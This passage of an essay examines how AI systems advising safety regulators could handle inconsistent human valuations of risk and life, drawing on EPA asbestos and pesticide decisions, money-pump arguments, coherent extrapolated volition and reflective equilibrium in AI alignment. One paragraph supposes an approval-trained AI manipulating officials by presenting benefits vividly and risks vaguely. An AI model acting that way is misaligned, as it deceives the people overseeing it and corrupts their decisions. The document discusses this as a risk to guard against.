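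A better default would separate the facts from the attitude to risk. The AI could give the chances of a missed cancer and of a complication, then explain that its recommendation assumes a strong wish to avoid missing a cancer. Paté-Cornell observes that patients rarely have access to the preferences built into medical systems and may accept the advice because the system usually has more information than they do. In her view there is no "right" attitude to risk, so users need to be able to see and change the one the system uses.

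People's freedom to choose their own level of risk should end where others bear the risk. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob in a self-driving car that lets the passenger set how much risk the car takes, and mentions that someone could be liable if it crashed on a high setting. Liability compensates people after a crash, but a pedestrian would have had no say over the setting. The developer could let passengers choose anything that affects only their own safety, and let them reduce the risk to others but not increase it. Few settings affect only the passenger on a public road, so whoever sets the traffic rules would make most of the decision.

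Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar argument from the developer's perspective. They argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do and have moral duties to society as well as to users, and that reckless agents could cause harm for which nobody is accountable. An AI's default attitude to risk also applies to every user who never changes it. A financial adviser who is too bold harms a few dozen clients, but a popular AI with the same fault in its default could expose millions of people to the same loss at once.

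### What developers currently ask of their models

AI companies' published guidelines combine obedience with limits. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command: the company's own rules, then those of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, the constitution generally favours that person's autonomy over protecting them.

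These rules address the authority argument fairly well, and they keep people able to correct a model. They help less with public risks. An AI at the EPA can't use a ranking of company, business and user to decide whether to follow the agency's view of the soot limit or the court's.

### How deference goes wrong

A deferential AI copies the contradictions in officials' choices, and it can do so much faster than officials can. The EPA decided on 39 asbestos products once, but an AI that handled thousands of permits a year in the same way could produce a new pair of decisions every day that put conflicting prices on saving a life. An agency could detect this by calculating the cost per life saved that the AI's recommendations imply. If the figures vary as much as those in the old decisions, for hazards that nobody can justify treating differently, the AI has learned the contradiction. The AI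 could reduce the problem without overruling anyone by showing officials both figures before it carries out their orders.

Some people will die because the AI did not object to its instructions. Suppose one programme pays up to $50 million to prevent a death and another pays only up to $5 million, with plenty of measures available at each price. Moving $100 million from the first to the second would give up 2 lives and save 20. The 18 extra deaths are hard to see because the AI followed both instructions correctly and nobody can name the victims. The evidence is in the records of rejected measures that would have saved lives for less money than those adopted elsewhere. These rejections led to avoidable deaths only if someone had the power to move the money.

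Deference also makes an AI's recommendations depend on who asks and how the question is worded. An AI that followed the majority answers in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment would give opposite plans to two cities with the same outbreak if one city's officials had read the options described as lives saved and the other's had read them described as deaths. A recommendation that changes when only the wording or the person asking changes does not reflect a settled value.

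Once an AI reliably follows someone, other people have more reason to influence that person. Comments from environmental groups and growers were already associated with large differences in the EPA's pesticide decisions. If one official's instructions governed an AI used throughout the agency, lobbyists would need to persuade only that official. The AI may also influence the instructions it receives. If its training rewards approval, it can earn more reward by describing a plan's benefits vividly and its risks vaguely, or by asking when the official is busy. Approval rates would then rise without better results, and officials who later saw the full facts would withdraw their approval.

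## Making the preferences consistent

An AI could replace the conflicting prices an agency puts on a life with a single price and act on that. The usual argument for this is that an agency with conflicting prices saves fewer lives than it could with the same money.

### Moving money to cheaper measures

Suppose that one measure prevents a death for p dollars and another prevents one for q dollars, with q lower than p. Moving X dollars from the first to the second changes the number of deaths prevented by

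X/q − X/p

which is positive. As long as an agency funds a measure that costs more per life than one it has turned down, it could save more people with the same money. When no such move is left, a single price separates the measures it funds from those it rejects.

The air pollution data that Van Houtven and Cropper collected contain a clear example. In 1989 the EPA required controls on waste piles at working uranium mills. These cost $500,000 a year and avoided 0.005 cancer cases a year, or $100 million per case. In the same year it set a standard for underground uranium mines and rejected a stricter one, which would have avoided another 0.15 cases a year for another $400,000, or about $2.7 million per case. If the EPA had dropped the mill controls and adopted the stricter mine standard, it would have avoided 0.145 more cases and saved $100,000 each year. Concern for the people at highest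 risk does not explain its choice. The mine standard left the most exposed person with a lifetime risk of 3 in 10,000, while the most exposed person near a mill faced only 1.6 in 10,000 before any controls. Officials may have doubted that mines could meet the stricter standard, but without a reason like that, the choice looks like an error.

Tengs and Graham applied the same argument to 185 measures when they estimated that better spending could save 60,200 more lives a year.

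The argument holds only if the lives are equal in every respect that matters and the money can be moved. Regulators often can't move the money. Mill owners paid for one uranium control and mine owners would have paid for the other, so the EPA had no fund to move and could only lower costs for one industry and raise them for the other. This would also have changed who was protected, since people living near the mills would have lost a little safety.

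### A hospital that never prices a life

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) uses a hospital example to show that people can follow a price without ever thinking of one. He starts from a psychology experiment about an administrator called Robert, who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the choice.

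Yudkowsky then gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 people, training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100, and the transplant saves one. Robert cares only about saving as many people as possible. If he succeeds, his choices will look as though he had set a price per life, perhaps accepting everything below $500,000 and rejecting everything above it, even if he has no figure in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, any price in that gap fits his choices equally well. But if no price fits them, he could have saved more people by spending the money differently.

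This is exactly true only when each option costs little compared with the budget. With $4 million left, Robert cannot buy a $5 million option that saves 15 people, so he may have to settle for one that saves 8 people for $4 million. The same problem arises with the two asbestos products. Dropping the ban on transmission components would have freed $200,000, which is less than the $490,000 that a ban on packing would have cost.

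Robert may also think that some lives count for more than others. Suppose he moves money so that 2 children live instead of 8 elderly patients. Elsewhere in the hospital, he gives up one child to save 2 elderly patients, and then another child to save 3. Overall, he has saved no more children and has lost 3 elderly patients. The first decision implies that a child counts for at least 4 elderly patients, and the second implies that a child counts for at most 2. Any fixed weight would have prevented the loss, whether it favoured children or not.

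An AI could therefore look for sets of decisions that leave people worse off by every standard they hold, as Robert's do. It can point out such losses without knowing how to weigh a child's life against an older person's.

### One price for the asbestos bans

Of the 21 asbestos bans with complete figures, 12 would have cost less than $5 million per cancer case avoided. Together, those 12 would have avoided about 185 of the 201 cases that all 21 bans would have avoided, for $42 million. The other nine would have cost $488 million, or 92% of the total cost, and avoided about 16 cases, or 8%.

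An AI could make these decisions consistent by choosing a threshold and banning every product that costs less than that per case. Van Houtven and Cropper's paper offers three candidates: $5 million from studies of wages in risky jobs, $49 million from the asbestos decisions themselves, and $194 million from the air pollution decisions after the 1987 court ruling. Applied to the 31 products with complete figures, they give these results:

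| Rule | Products banned | Total cost ($ million) | Cancer cases avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $5 million | 12 | 42 | 184.7 |
| The EPA's actual decisions | 21 | 530 | 200.6 |
| Threshold of $49 million | 21 | 549 | 201.3 |
| Threshold of $194 million | 25 | 712 | 203.1 |

Each threshold is consistent, and the argument about moving money gives no reason to prefer one to another. The $49 million threshold gives the same number of bans as the EPA chose, but it bans packing and a second group of gaskets instead of shingles and transmission components.

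Consistency alone gains little here. If the EPA had spent the same $530 million in strict order of cost per case, and could even have banned part of a product when the money ran short, it would have avoided only about 0.25 more cancers, so its list was already close to the best available for the money. The choice of threshold matters much more. Raising it from $5 million to $49 million per case costs another $507 million and avoids 16.6 more cases, at an average of $31 million each. The serious dispute is therefore about how much to spend.

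### Rules that cost more lives than they save

One argument puts a limit on the price without comparing lives with anything except other lives: a rule can make people so much poorer that it causes more deaths than it prevents. Broughel and Viscusi calculate this break-even point, or cut-off, as

cut-off = VSL / m

where m is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend on health. Suppose m is 0.1 and people's own health spending prevents one death for every $9.4 million, the Department of Transportation's VSL for 2015. A rule that costs $94 million then reduces health spending by $9.4 million, which causes one death.

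To estimate m, Broughel and Viscusi take the share of income that goes to health care, which they put between 10.9% and 17.8%. They multiply it by 0.7, because health spending rises by about 7% when income rises by 10%. Dividing $9.4 million by the results gives their range of $75.4 million to $123.2 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) updates the range to $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019.

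Viscusi's first estimate, from 1994, is closer in time to the EPA's asbestos decisions. It was $50 million in 1990 dollars, almost the same as the $49 million those decisions imply. If both figures are right, a ban at the highest cost per case the agency would accept would have caused about as many deaths as it prevented, and the ban on shingles, at $77 million per case, would have caused more.

Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would adopt every rule below the cut-off, because each one saves lives on balance. That person's price would therefore be the cut-off. Most people also want money for things other than staying alive, so their price would be lower, but an AI cannot work out from this argument how much lower.

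The cut-off is uncertain. Studies that compare the death rates of richer and poorer people give much lower figures for the United States, between $8 million and $26 million. But illness also makes people poorer, and education affects both income and health, so these studies probably overstate how many deaths a loss of income causes. The White House budget office once held up a workplace safety rule, arguing that its cost might raise the death rate. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, made a similar objection to that argument, saying that a correlation between income and mortality did not establish a cause.

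Broughel and Viscusi avoid that problem by deriving the cut-off from theory, but they have to assume that people's health spending saves lives at the rate the VSL implies. If half of the lost spending would not have affected anyone's survival, the cut-off would double. People also buy safety through better food, housing and cars, and counting that would lower the cut-off. The cut-off also depends on who pays. One study they cite found it was about twice as high for the richest fifth of Americans as for the poorest fifth, so a rule does more harm when poor people bear its cost.

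According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, agencies' analyses of major rules usually leave these deaths out. An AI that learns from the agencies' decisions should not assume that officials considered the deaths and accepted them.

### Money pumps

Money pumps give people a reason to be consistent whatever they care about. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a new professor who has been offered a full professorship. He prefers a well-paid assistant post to the full professorship, an associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges him $20 for each of these three exchanges in turn, so he ends up with his original offer and $60 less.

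A professor who foresaw these offers would know that he would pay at the end to exchange the associate post for the full one, so he would stop after the first exchange and keep the assistant post. Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the order of the offers. The dean now starts by offering to settle the matter with the full professorship for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. If he refuses everything, he keeps the full professorship for free.

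The professor reasons backwards. At the last step, he would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The step before is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would choose the associate post. So his first choice is between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up as an associate professor. He pays, although he could have kept the same job for nothing. Foresight does not protect him, because he cannot trust himself to refuse the later offers.

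The EPA's asbestos decisions don't form a preference cycle, and they conflict only if cancers from different products count equally. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. By that rule, an AI could treat cancers from different products as different outcomes only if it had a reason why someone might rationally care which product caused them.

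### Preferences with gaps

Money pumps are less effective against people who cannot compare some options. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably doesn't, so they have a gap in their preferences, and no single scale of value can represent those preferences.

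Such a person could still lose money. They might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without accepting anything they considered worse than what they had. Thornley proposes that people never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a person who had given up the egg would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that someone who knows which trades are coming, and whose firm preferences contain no loops, can always follow the rule without acting against any of those preferences.

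Gustafsson would reject the rule. He thinks the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open, so it should not matter that the person once had the egg. That view seems too strict for a public agency, because people expect an agency to remember what it refused last year and to treat similar cases alike.

So an AI does not need an exact price for every kind of death and could work with a range. Suppose officials would pay $10 million to avoid a cancer case, would not pay $50 million, and had no settled view about prices in between. The AI would then ban 14 of the 31 asbestos products, leave 10 alone and refer the other seven to the officials. Thornley's rule would still apply to those seven. Officials who had refused a ban at $20 million per case should not later accept an otherwise similar one at $43 million.

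### Gambles with lives

The standard theory also requires people to be consistent about gambles. Suppose an official prefers a programme that is certain to save 100 people to one with a 90% chance of saving 120. She then learns that a coin toss will decide whether the chosen programme goes ahead. The choice is now between a 50% chance of saving 100 people and a 45% chance of saving 120, and she prefers the second. The coin toss halves both chances, so under expected utility theory, she has no reason to change her mind. This is the Allais paradox with lives in place of money.

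*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* shows how a version of this case with sums of money leads to a guaranteed loss, and the same method works on the official. A switch is initially set to the programme that saves 100 people. Before the coin toss, she pays a small fee to move it to the other programme. The coin lands in her favour, so she now faces the original choice and pays another fee to move the switch back to where it started.

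Buchak's theory can make both preferences rational by giving the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose the official counts a 90% chance as 0.80, a 50% chance as 0.30 and a 45% chance as 0.27. Then

100 > 0.80 × 120 = 96

0.30 × 100 = 30 < 0.27 × 120 = 32.4

and one rule produces both choices. An official who followed it could avoid the double fee by foreseeing that she would switch back, and leaving the switch alone. But she would then be stuck with the programme she likes less at that moment. *On expected utility, part 2* makes a related objection. It seems strange to want one option in the event that a coin lands heads, and then to want the other as soon as it does.

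This objection has some force, but it does not show that caution about gambles is a mistake in itself. An AI can often leave that question open, because most safety rules involve little uncertainty about the total number of lives saved. A rule that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 100 million people saves 1,000 lives on average, and if the risks are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that. Attitudes to gambles matter more when one unknown fact affects everybody, such as whether the fibres that replace asbestos also cause cancer.

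### Why an incoherent agent would want to change

All of these arguments assume that the person regards the loss as a loss, but someone with conflicting preferences might not. An official might consider preventing a cancer worth exactly $49 million in one office and exactly $5 million in another, although she regards the cancers as the same. She could pay $49 million to prevent one, then accept $5 million to let another happen. Each trade would seem fair to her, but together they would cost $44 million and leave the number of cancers unchanged.

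She could respond by making her preferences consistent. But she could also conclude that $5 million and $49 million are worth the same to her, since a series of fair trades leads from one to the other. With enough such trades, she would value almost everything equally. She would then have no more reason to make her preferences consistent than to make them less consistent.

Real people, however, hold some preferences much more firmly than others. An official who saw both trades together would probably object to losing $44 million. Most people are sure that fewer deaths are better if nothing else changes, but much less sure what a prevented death is worth in dollars. The firm judgment gives them a reason to revise the weak one. Before an AI resolves a conflict between two of a person's judgments, it should therefore identify which one the person holds more firmly.

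### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious plan for making people's preferences consistent. An AI far more powerful than any regulator's assistant would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they converge.

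People sometimes choose the wrong thing because they have a false belief. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in one sense he wants box B, and a friend who handed him box A would not be helping him. The EPA's asbestos decisions may be similar, because the agency assumed that asbestos substitutes were harmless. If some substitutes also cause cancer, the agency might have allowed some asbestos products to stay on the market had it known.

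Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong as the AI predicts what people would want. Their wishes may become unpredictable (spread), contradict themselves (muddle), or end up so far from people's present views that nobody today could understand them (distance). A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He says the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop and ask a programmer, or shut down.

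Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to shrink as people learned the facts. The findings of Slovic and colleagues only partly support this, because the public and experts disagreed about more than the number of deaths. Knowing more would correct some of the differences in the price put on a life, but probably not those that come from dread or objections to imposed risks.

The proposal also leaves its designers with several decisions, including which starting definition of what people "want" to use. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final results, but he accepts this if the resulting world is a good one to live in. A regulator could end up with 12 asbestos bans under one definition and 25 under another.

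The order of the reasoning can also matter. Yudkowsky would first ask which of their desires people want the AI to count, and then what they want overall. Suppose someone who dreads nuclear accidents wrongly believes that they kill thousands of people every year. If the AI asks her now whether her dread should count, she may say yes, but she may say no if it corrects her belief first. The AI has to start with her as she is and work forward, because it would need a definition of wisdom to find her wisest possible self and ask that self instead.

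Then the designers must decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive and rejects giving extra weight to the wise or kind, since somebody would have to pick them. He admits that a selfish majority of 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%. This is a practical concern because rules on toxic substances often protect a small group at the expense of a much larger one. Some of the people at risk may not have been born yet, and the AI could consider them only if people alive today would want it to.

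The last decision is what to do if the wishes never converge. Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few alternatives, such as looking further ahead or using another order of reasoning. He suggests a limit of about three attempts, because otherwise they could keep trying until they got the answer they liked. If those attempts fail, he would have the AI give up, on the grounds that humanity does not want anything coherent. A safety regulator cannot give up so easily, because people go on breathing the fibres if it makes no decision about a product.

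Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might abandon the idea within a year, and he offered no technical method for carrying it out. The same essay contains a more modest rule that is easier to use. He thinks people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. Current AI systems should probably follow that rule too. Officials might readily agree to exchange the uranium mill controls for the stricter mine standard once they saw the figures, but they would be much less likely to agree that every cancer is worth $5 million.

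### How corrections go wrong

An AI that fits a single price for risk to people's decisions may treat a real value as noise. The developer can check for this by looking at the decisions that the price fails to explain. Mistakes should be scattered among all kinds of hazards. If most of the exceptions have something in common, such as involving risks people did not choose, they probably reflect something people care about. The developer should then add that feature to the model and see whether the exceptions disappear.

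A single price can also look much more exact than it is. Setting the threshold at the bottom of the confidence interval for the asbestos estimate gives 16 bans, and setting it at the top gives 21. Banning the second group of gaskets would cost $48.2 million per case, and the unrounded estimate is $48.6 million, so a decision worth $50 million would depend on a difference of less than 1%. If a recommendation changes within the interval, the AI should say that the evidence is inconclusive.

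There is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction. *Human errors, human values* discusses people who would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save them. To make these preferences consistent, someone has to pick one of the two intuitions and apply it to both cases. The asbestos pair also allows two consistent policies. Banning both products would cost $690,000 and avoid 0.0118 cancer cases, while banning neither would cost nothing and avoid none. A developer can test whether the result depends on the order of the cases by running the procedure again with them in another order. If the result changes, a choice that people should have made was determined by the order.

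Some corrections are hard to reverse. If an AI settled on $5 million per case and allowed asbestos roof coatings and pipe, raising the price later would not help anyone already exposed. If it settled on $49 million and the factories closed, the owners would lose money, but the government could lift the ban. When the price is in doubt, the AI has some reason to prefer the mistake that people can reverse. It should be most suspicious of its own reasoning when a new price would permit an exposure that officials have so far prohibited.

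Finally, the AI may produce a result that nobody supports. It could average the $5 million from wage studies and the $49 million from the asbestos decisions to get $27 million, which would lead to 16 bans. The $27 million figure does not describe what workers accept or what the EPA was willing to pay. It might still be a reasonable compromise, but the AI would need to find people on both sides who accepted it after learning where it came from and which products it would leave on the market.

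## Revising judgments and principles together

A compromise price for preventing a cancer needs the support of people who may not yet know what they think about it. They can work that out through reflective equilibrium, comparing their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revising both until they fit. An AI can supply facts, point out conflicts and calculate consequences, but the people themselves decide what to give up.

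### From considered judgments to principles

The American philosopher John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium, but the idea is older. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) traces it to Nelson Goodman, who wrote in 1955 about how people justify rules of reasoning. In Goodman's account, people test a rule against the particular inferences they accept, and test those inferences against the rule.

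Rawls applied this to justice, starting from what he called considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, someone making a considered judgment should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the result. The last condition is hard to meet in safety regulation because nearly everyone, for example, buys and eats food grown with pesticides. A panel could leave out people with a large financial stake, such as pesticide manufacturers, but it would be odd to leave out farm workers, who bear the risk.

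Rawls would also discard judgments that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be rejected later but is no reason to ignore it from the start. Raz's view suits questions about risk better, since most people hesitate to put any price on a life. A panel could record how sure each person is and revise the least certain judgments first.

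The person then looks for principles that explain the judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they give up whichever seems less credible after considering both. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points."

In the narrow version of the method, people look for principles that match their initial judgments and make only small corrections. This may do little more than make their prejudices consistent. Rawls and his fellow philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of the initial judgments can change.

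Daniels added that a background theory needs some support of its own. Suppose someone defends spending less to protect farm workers by saying that their wages already compensate them for the danger. Wage data could support this claim, but if the only reason to believe it is a feeling that the workers deserve less protection, the claim gives that feeling no further support.

Coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI predict what people would eventually conclude. In reflective equilibrium, people do the reasoning themselves, and they can reach an answer the AI would not have chosen for them. For example, they may learn that more people die because they distinguish between two kinds of death, and still decide to keep the distinction.

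### One round on pesticide risks

Suppose someone begins with three judgments:

1. Equal lives deserve equal spending.
2. Imposed risks deserve more protection than chosen ones.
3. A worker's cancer counts no less than a consumer's.

Let w be the most a regulator should spend to prevent one case of cancer in a worker who applies pesticides, and c the most it should spend to prevent one in a consumer. Equal spending requires w = c, and the judgment about workers requires w ≥ c. But if workers choose their exposure and consumers do not, the judgment about imposed risks requires c > w, which contradicts both of the other conditions.

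The EPA's pesticide decisions fit only the judgment about workers. Van Houtven and Cropper estimated that those decisions implied a w of about $52 million and a c below $100,000.

Before giving up a judgment or a principle, the person should check the facts. The median lifetime cancer risk in these data was 1 in 1,000 for applicators and 1 in 100 million for consumers. By the formula behind the Russian roulette example, a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies paying only 0.1% more. Resources for the Future puts the highest estimated risk at 1 in 10, for applicators using the fumigant ethylene dibromide, and even that would justify paying only about 11% more.

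Whether workers choose the risk is also partly a question of fact. Van Houtven and Cropper point out that exposure may not be voluntary for workers unaware of the danger. If no applicator knew about the risk, the second judgment would give consumers no priority, and an equal price would satisfy all three judgments. But some applicators presumably read the warnings and accept the risk for the pay, so the judgments still conflict in their case.

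One reasonable response is to stop using the second judgment as a rule about spending, and hold that society should pay the same to prevent any cancer. Someone who does this can still think it wrong to impose a risk, and want the law to require warnings or punish companies that hide the danger.

Another person may be surer that imposed risks matter more. They could limit the first judgment to people who face risks on the same terms, and the third to workers who have not knowingly accepted the danger. Their principle might be that preventing a cancer from an imposed risk is worth twice as much as preventing one from a chosen risk.

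These principles lead to different decisions. Suppose a regulator can impose $60 million in costs, and preventing a cancer costs $10 million among informed applicators and $15 million among consumers. Under the equal price, the regulator would protect the applicators and prevent six cancers. Under the double weight, it would protect the consumers and prevent only four, because those four count as eight. It would also protect the consumers under any other weight above 1.5.

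The second person should see that the weight leads to two more cancers. They might then lower it, or decide that protecting people who had no choice is worth the additional cancers. If they keep the weight after considering this, an AI has no basis for calling their choice a slip.

Both people would reject a policy that values preventing a worker's cancer 500 times as much as preventing a consumer's. They could agree to protect consumers better without agreeing on why. But the EPA may never have had such a policy. Its officials may have distrusted the estimates for consumers. That would change what we can infer from the record about the EPA, but the two people would still disagree about the $60 million.

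### A formal model of the process

It is hard to tell from such examples whether the method usually leads people to the same conclusions. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of the method. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences and the logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, which may contradict each other in ways they have not noticed. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool.

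The model scores each combination of commitments C and theory T by

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀)

where C₀ is the set of initial commitments and the three weights add up to 1. A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person does not accept. S measures how systematic the theory is, and is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. F measures how faithful the person remains to their initial commitments.

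The simulated person first picks the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory. They repeat these two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

One example uses seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone who starts by accepting 3 to 7 can reach either of two equally good end points. If they adopt sentence 1 as their principle, they keep 3, 4 and 5, reverse 6 and drop 7. If they adopt sentence 2, they keep 5, 6 and 7, reverse 4 and drop 3. The pesticide case is similar, since each person gives up some judgments to keep others.

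Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points in this pool. It reached a combination with the highest possible score in 95% of the runs. In three-quarters of those runs, the commitments exactly matched the theory's implications, a result they call a full equilibrium.

The model's results depend as much on its weights as on its logic. In these runs, α_S was 0.55 and α_F was 0.10, so simplicity counted for far more than loyalty to the original judgments. A developer who used such a model on people's views about risk could push those views towards a single price for every life by raising α_S, because one price is a simple principle with many implications. The model also treats every commitment as equally firm. Its designers acknowledge that real people hold some judgments much more strongly than others and use these differences to decide what to revise.

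### Whether different starting points converge

Freivogel used this model to test whether people who start with different views end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random pools of seven sentences and, for each pool, gave two simulated people each a random set of initial commitments. In 2,444 of these pairs, each person reached exactly one full equilibrium. Only 648 of those pairs, about 27%, reached the same one.

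Compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement, was more common. Two sets of views are compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people reached full equilibrium, the share with compatible views rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this increase came from people removing their own contradictions, because a pair counts as incompatible whenever either person's views are inconsistent.

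Freivogel also started the process from every possible set of commitments in 30 pools. In the median pool, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different end points. The method therefore rules out most positions, but it does not settle individual questions, because in all 30 pools every sentence was accepted at one end point and denied at another.

People rarely consider all the relevant cases at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten people who consider cases one at a time. When a rule conflicts with an intuition, a simulated person can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the rule, or change how strictly they apply it. When the ten people started with little in common, they ended with almost ten different positions.

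They came close to agreement only when they had the same starting rule, way of handling conflicts, ranking of the features that matter, number of intuitions and order of cases. Having intuitions about more of the cases usually made them diverge further, because each conflict gave them another chance to change their rules differently. Discussing more cases may therefore not bring a panel on safety spending closer to agreement.

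The simulated people in both studies never talk to each other or reconsider their views because someone disagrees. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also do not let them reopen a decided case, which probably gives early cases more influence than they would have in a real discussion. Their results are a warning about people who reason alone, and suggest that any agreement in a real group depends heavily on discussion.

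*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It proposes methods for making a model's judgments more coherent and links coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. However, testing accuracy requires a known answer, and there is none for how much more an imposed risk should count than a voluntary one.

### Principles and cases in AI training

Most work on AI values does not collect principles. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. The main exception is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

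Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this resembles reflective equilibrium but works in only one direction, since the model's answers are corrected to fit the principles but no one revises the principles when an answer is troubling. The paper is a philosophical proposal and includes no experiment. Developers do sometimes rewrite their constitutions, but they can do so without asking the people whose judgments conflict with the text.

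Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles. Participants proposed statements and voted on them using the online platform Polis, and the organisers kept those with enough support within the different opinion groups. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that many of the principles would be too vague to serve as laws. Nearly everyone could vote for a principle such as "protect people from harm", but an AI still couldn't use it to decide whether to protect the six applicators or the four consumers.

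One remedy is to add cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that the platform could generate sample cases from the principles each person supports and ask that person to decide them. It would then show cases that involve several principles to people who had chosen different ones. If they reached the same verdict, the developer could use it even though they disagreed about the reasons. This would suit the pesticide example, where both people want better protection for consumers than the recorded prices imply. The paper says experiments are still necessary.

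Something close to this already exists for online communities. *PolicyCraft* (2024) lets members vote on whether to allow particular actions, regardless of the current rules, and then use those cases to criticise and revise the rules. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots. Members propose a change to their bot's instructions, and the system generates situations that might expose a gap in the instructions or a disagreement in the group. Members vote on these cases, edit the instructions, and adopt them once they broadly agree.

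In a validation study, participants found that these cases revealed more ways to improve the bot and had more potential to bring out disagreements than standard test cases. Six communities on the chat platform Discord then used the system for five days to adapt bots to their own norms. The results support using difficult cases to improve rules. But a community can fix a badly behaved bot the next day, which makes its decisions much easier than those about exposure to a carcinogen.

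Other projects look at people's reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a process that turns each participant's values into short written cards and records which card people consider wiser in a given context. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward. This is encouraging, but people could also feel clearer after a conversation that had led them to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached.

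*Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives criteria for judging a constitution drawn from people's reasons and values, including consensus (a diverse community could reasonably accept it) and coherence (its principles do not contradict each other). A constitution can have consensus without coherence. For example, a community might accept both "every life counts equally" and "imposed risks count double", and the constitution would then need a further rule for cases like the $60 million choice.

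Developers also have to decide how much of a constitution people can change. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping commitments based on human rights and democratic values relatively fixed, while letting the public revise more practical provisions over time. For safety spending, the fixed part could include a ban on valuing lives differently by race, and the revisable part could include how much weight to give imposed risks. A community has good reason not to put basic rights to a vote whenever a panel meets, even though strict reflective equilibrium would leave everything open to revision.

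### Citizens deliberating about safety spending

Rawls and Daniels first described a method for one person, but a regulator must justify its principles to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several public versions. In one, people each reach their own equilibrium and then look for conclusions they share. In another, researchers interview people and revise a theory in response. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did this in a study of social disadvantage, interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them.

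A third version collects the public's judgments about cases and leaves the principles to a theorist, since many people have no settled principles or have conflicting ones. The serious drawback for safety spending is that the people who gave the judgments never see the principle built from them, so they cannot object to its consequences. British Rail's experience shows the risk of leaving principles to experts. It placed a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents, but most of the passengers whom researchers later asked did not share the concern behind that choice.

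The British studies of road and rail safety included some parts of a better process, such as group discussions and choices between kinds of death. To complete the process, researchers would turn the answers into a spending rule, then show the same people which measures it would fund and which deaths it would not prevent. Participants could then change the rule, change their earlier answers, or keep both and explain what difference between the cases justifies doing so.

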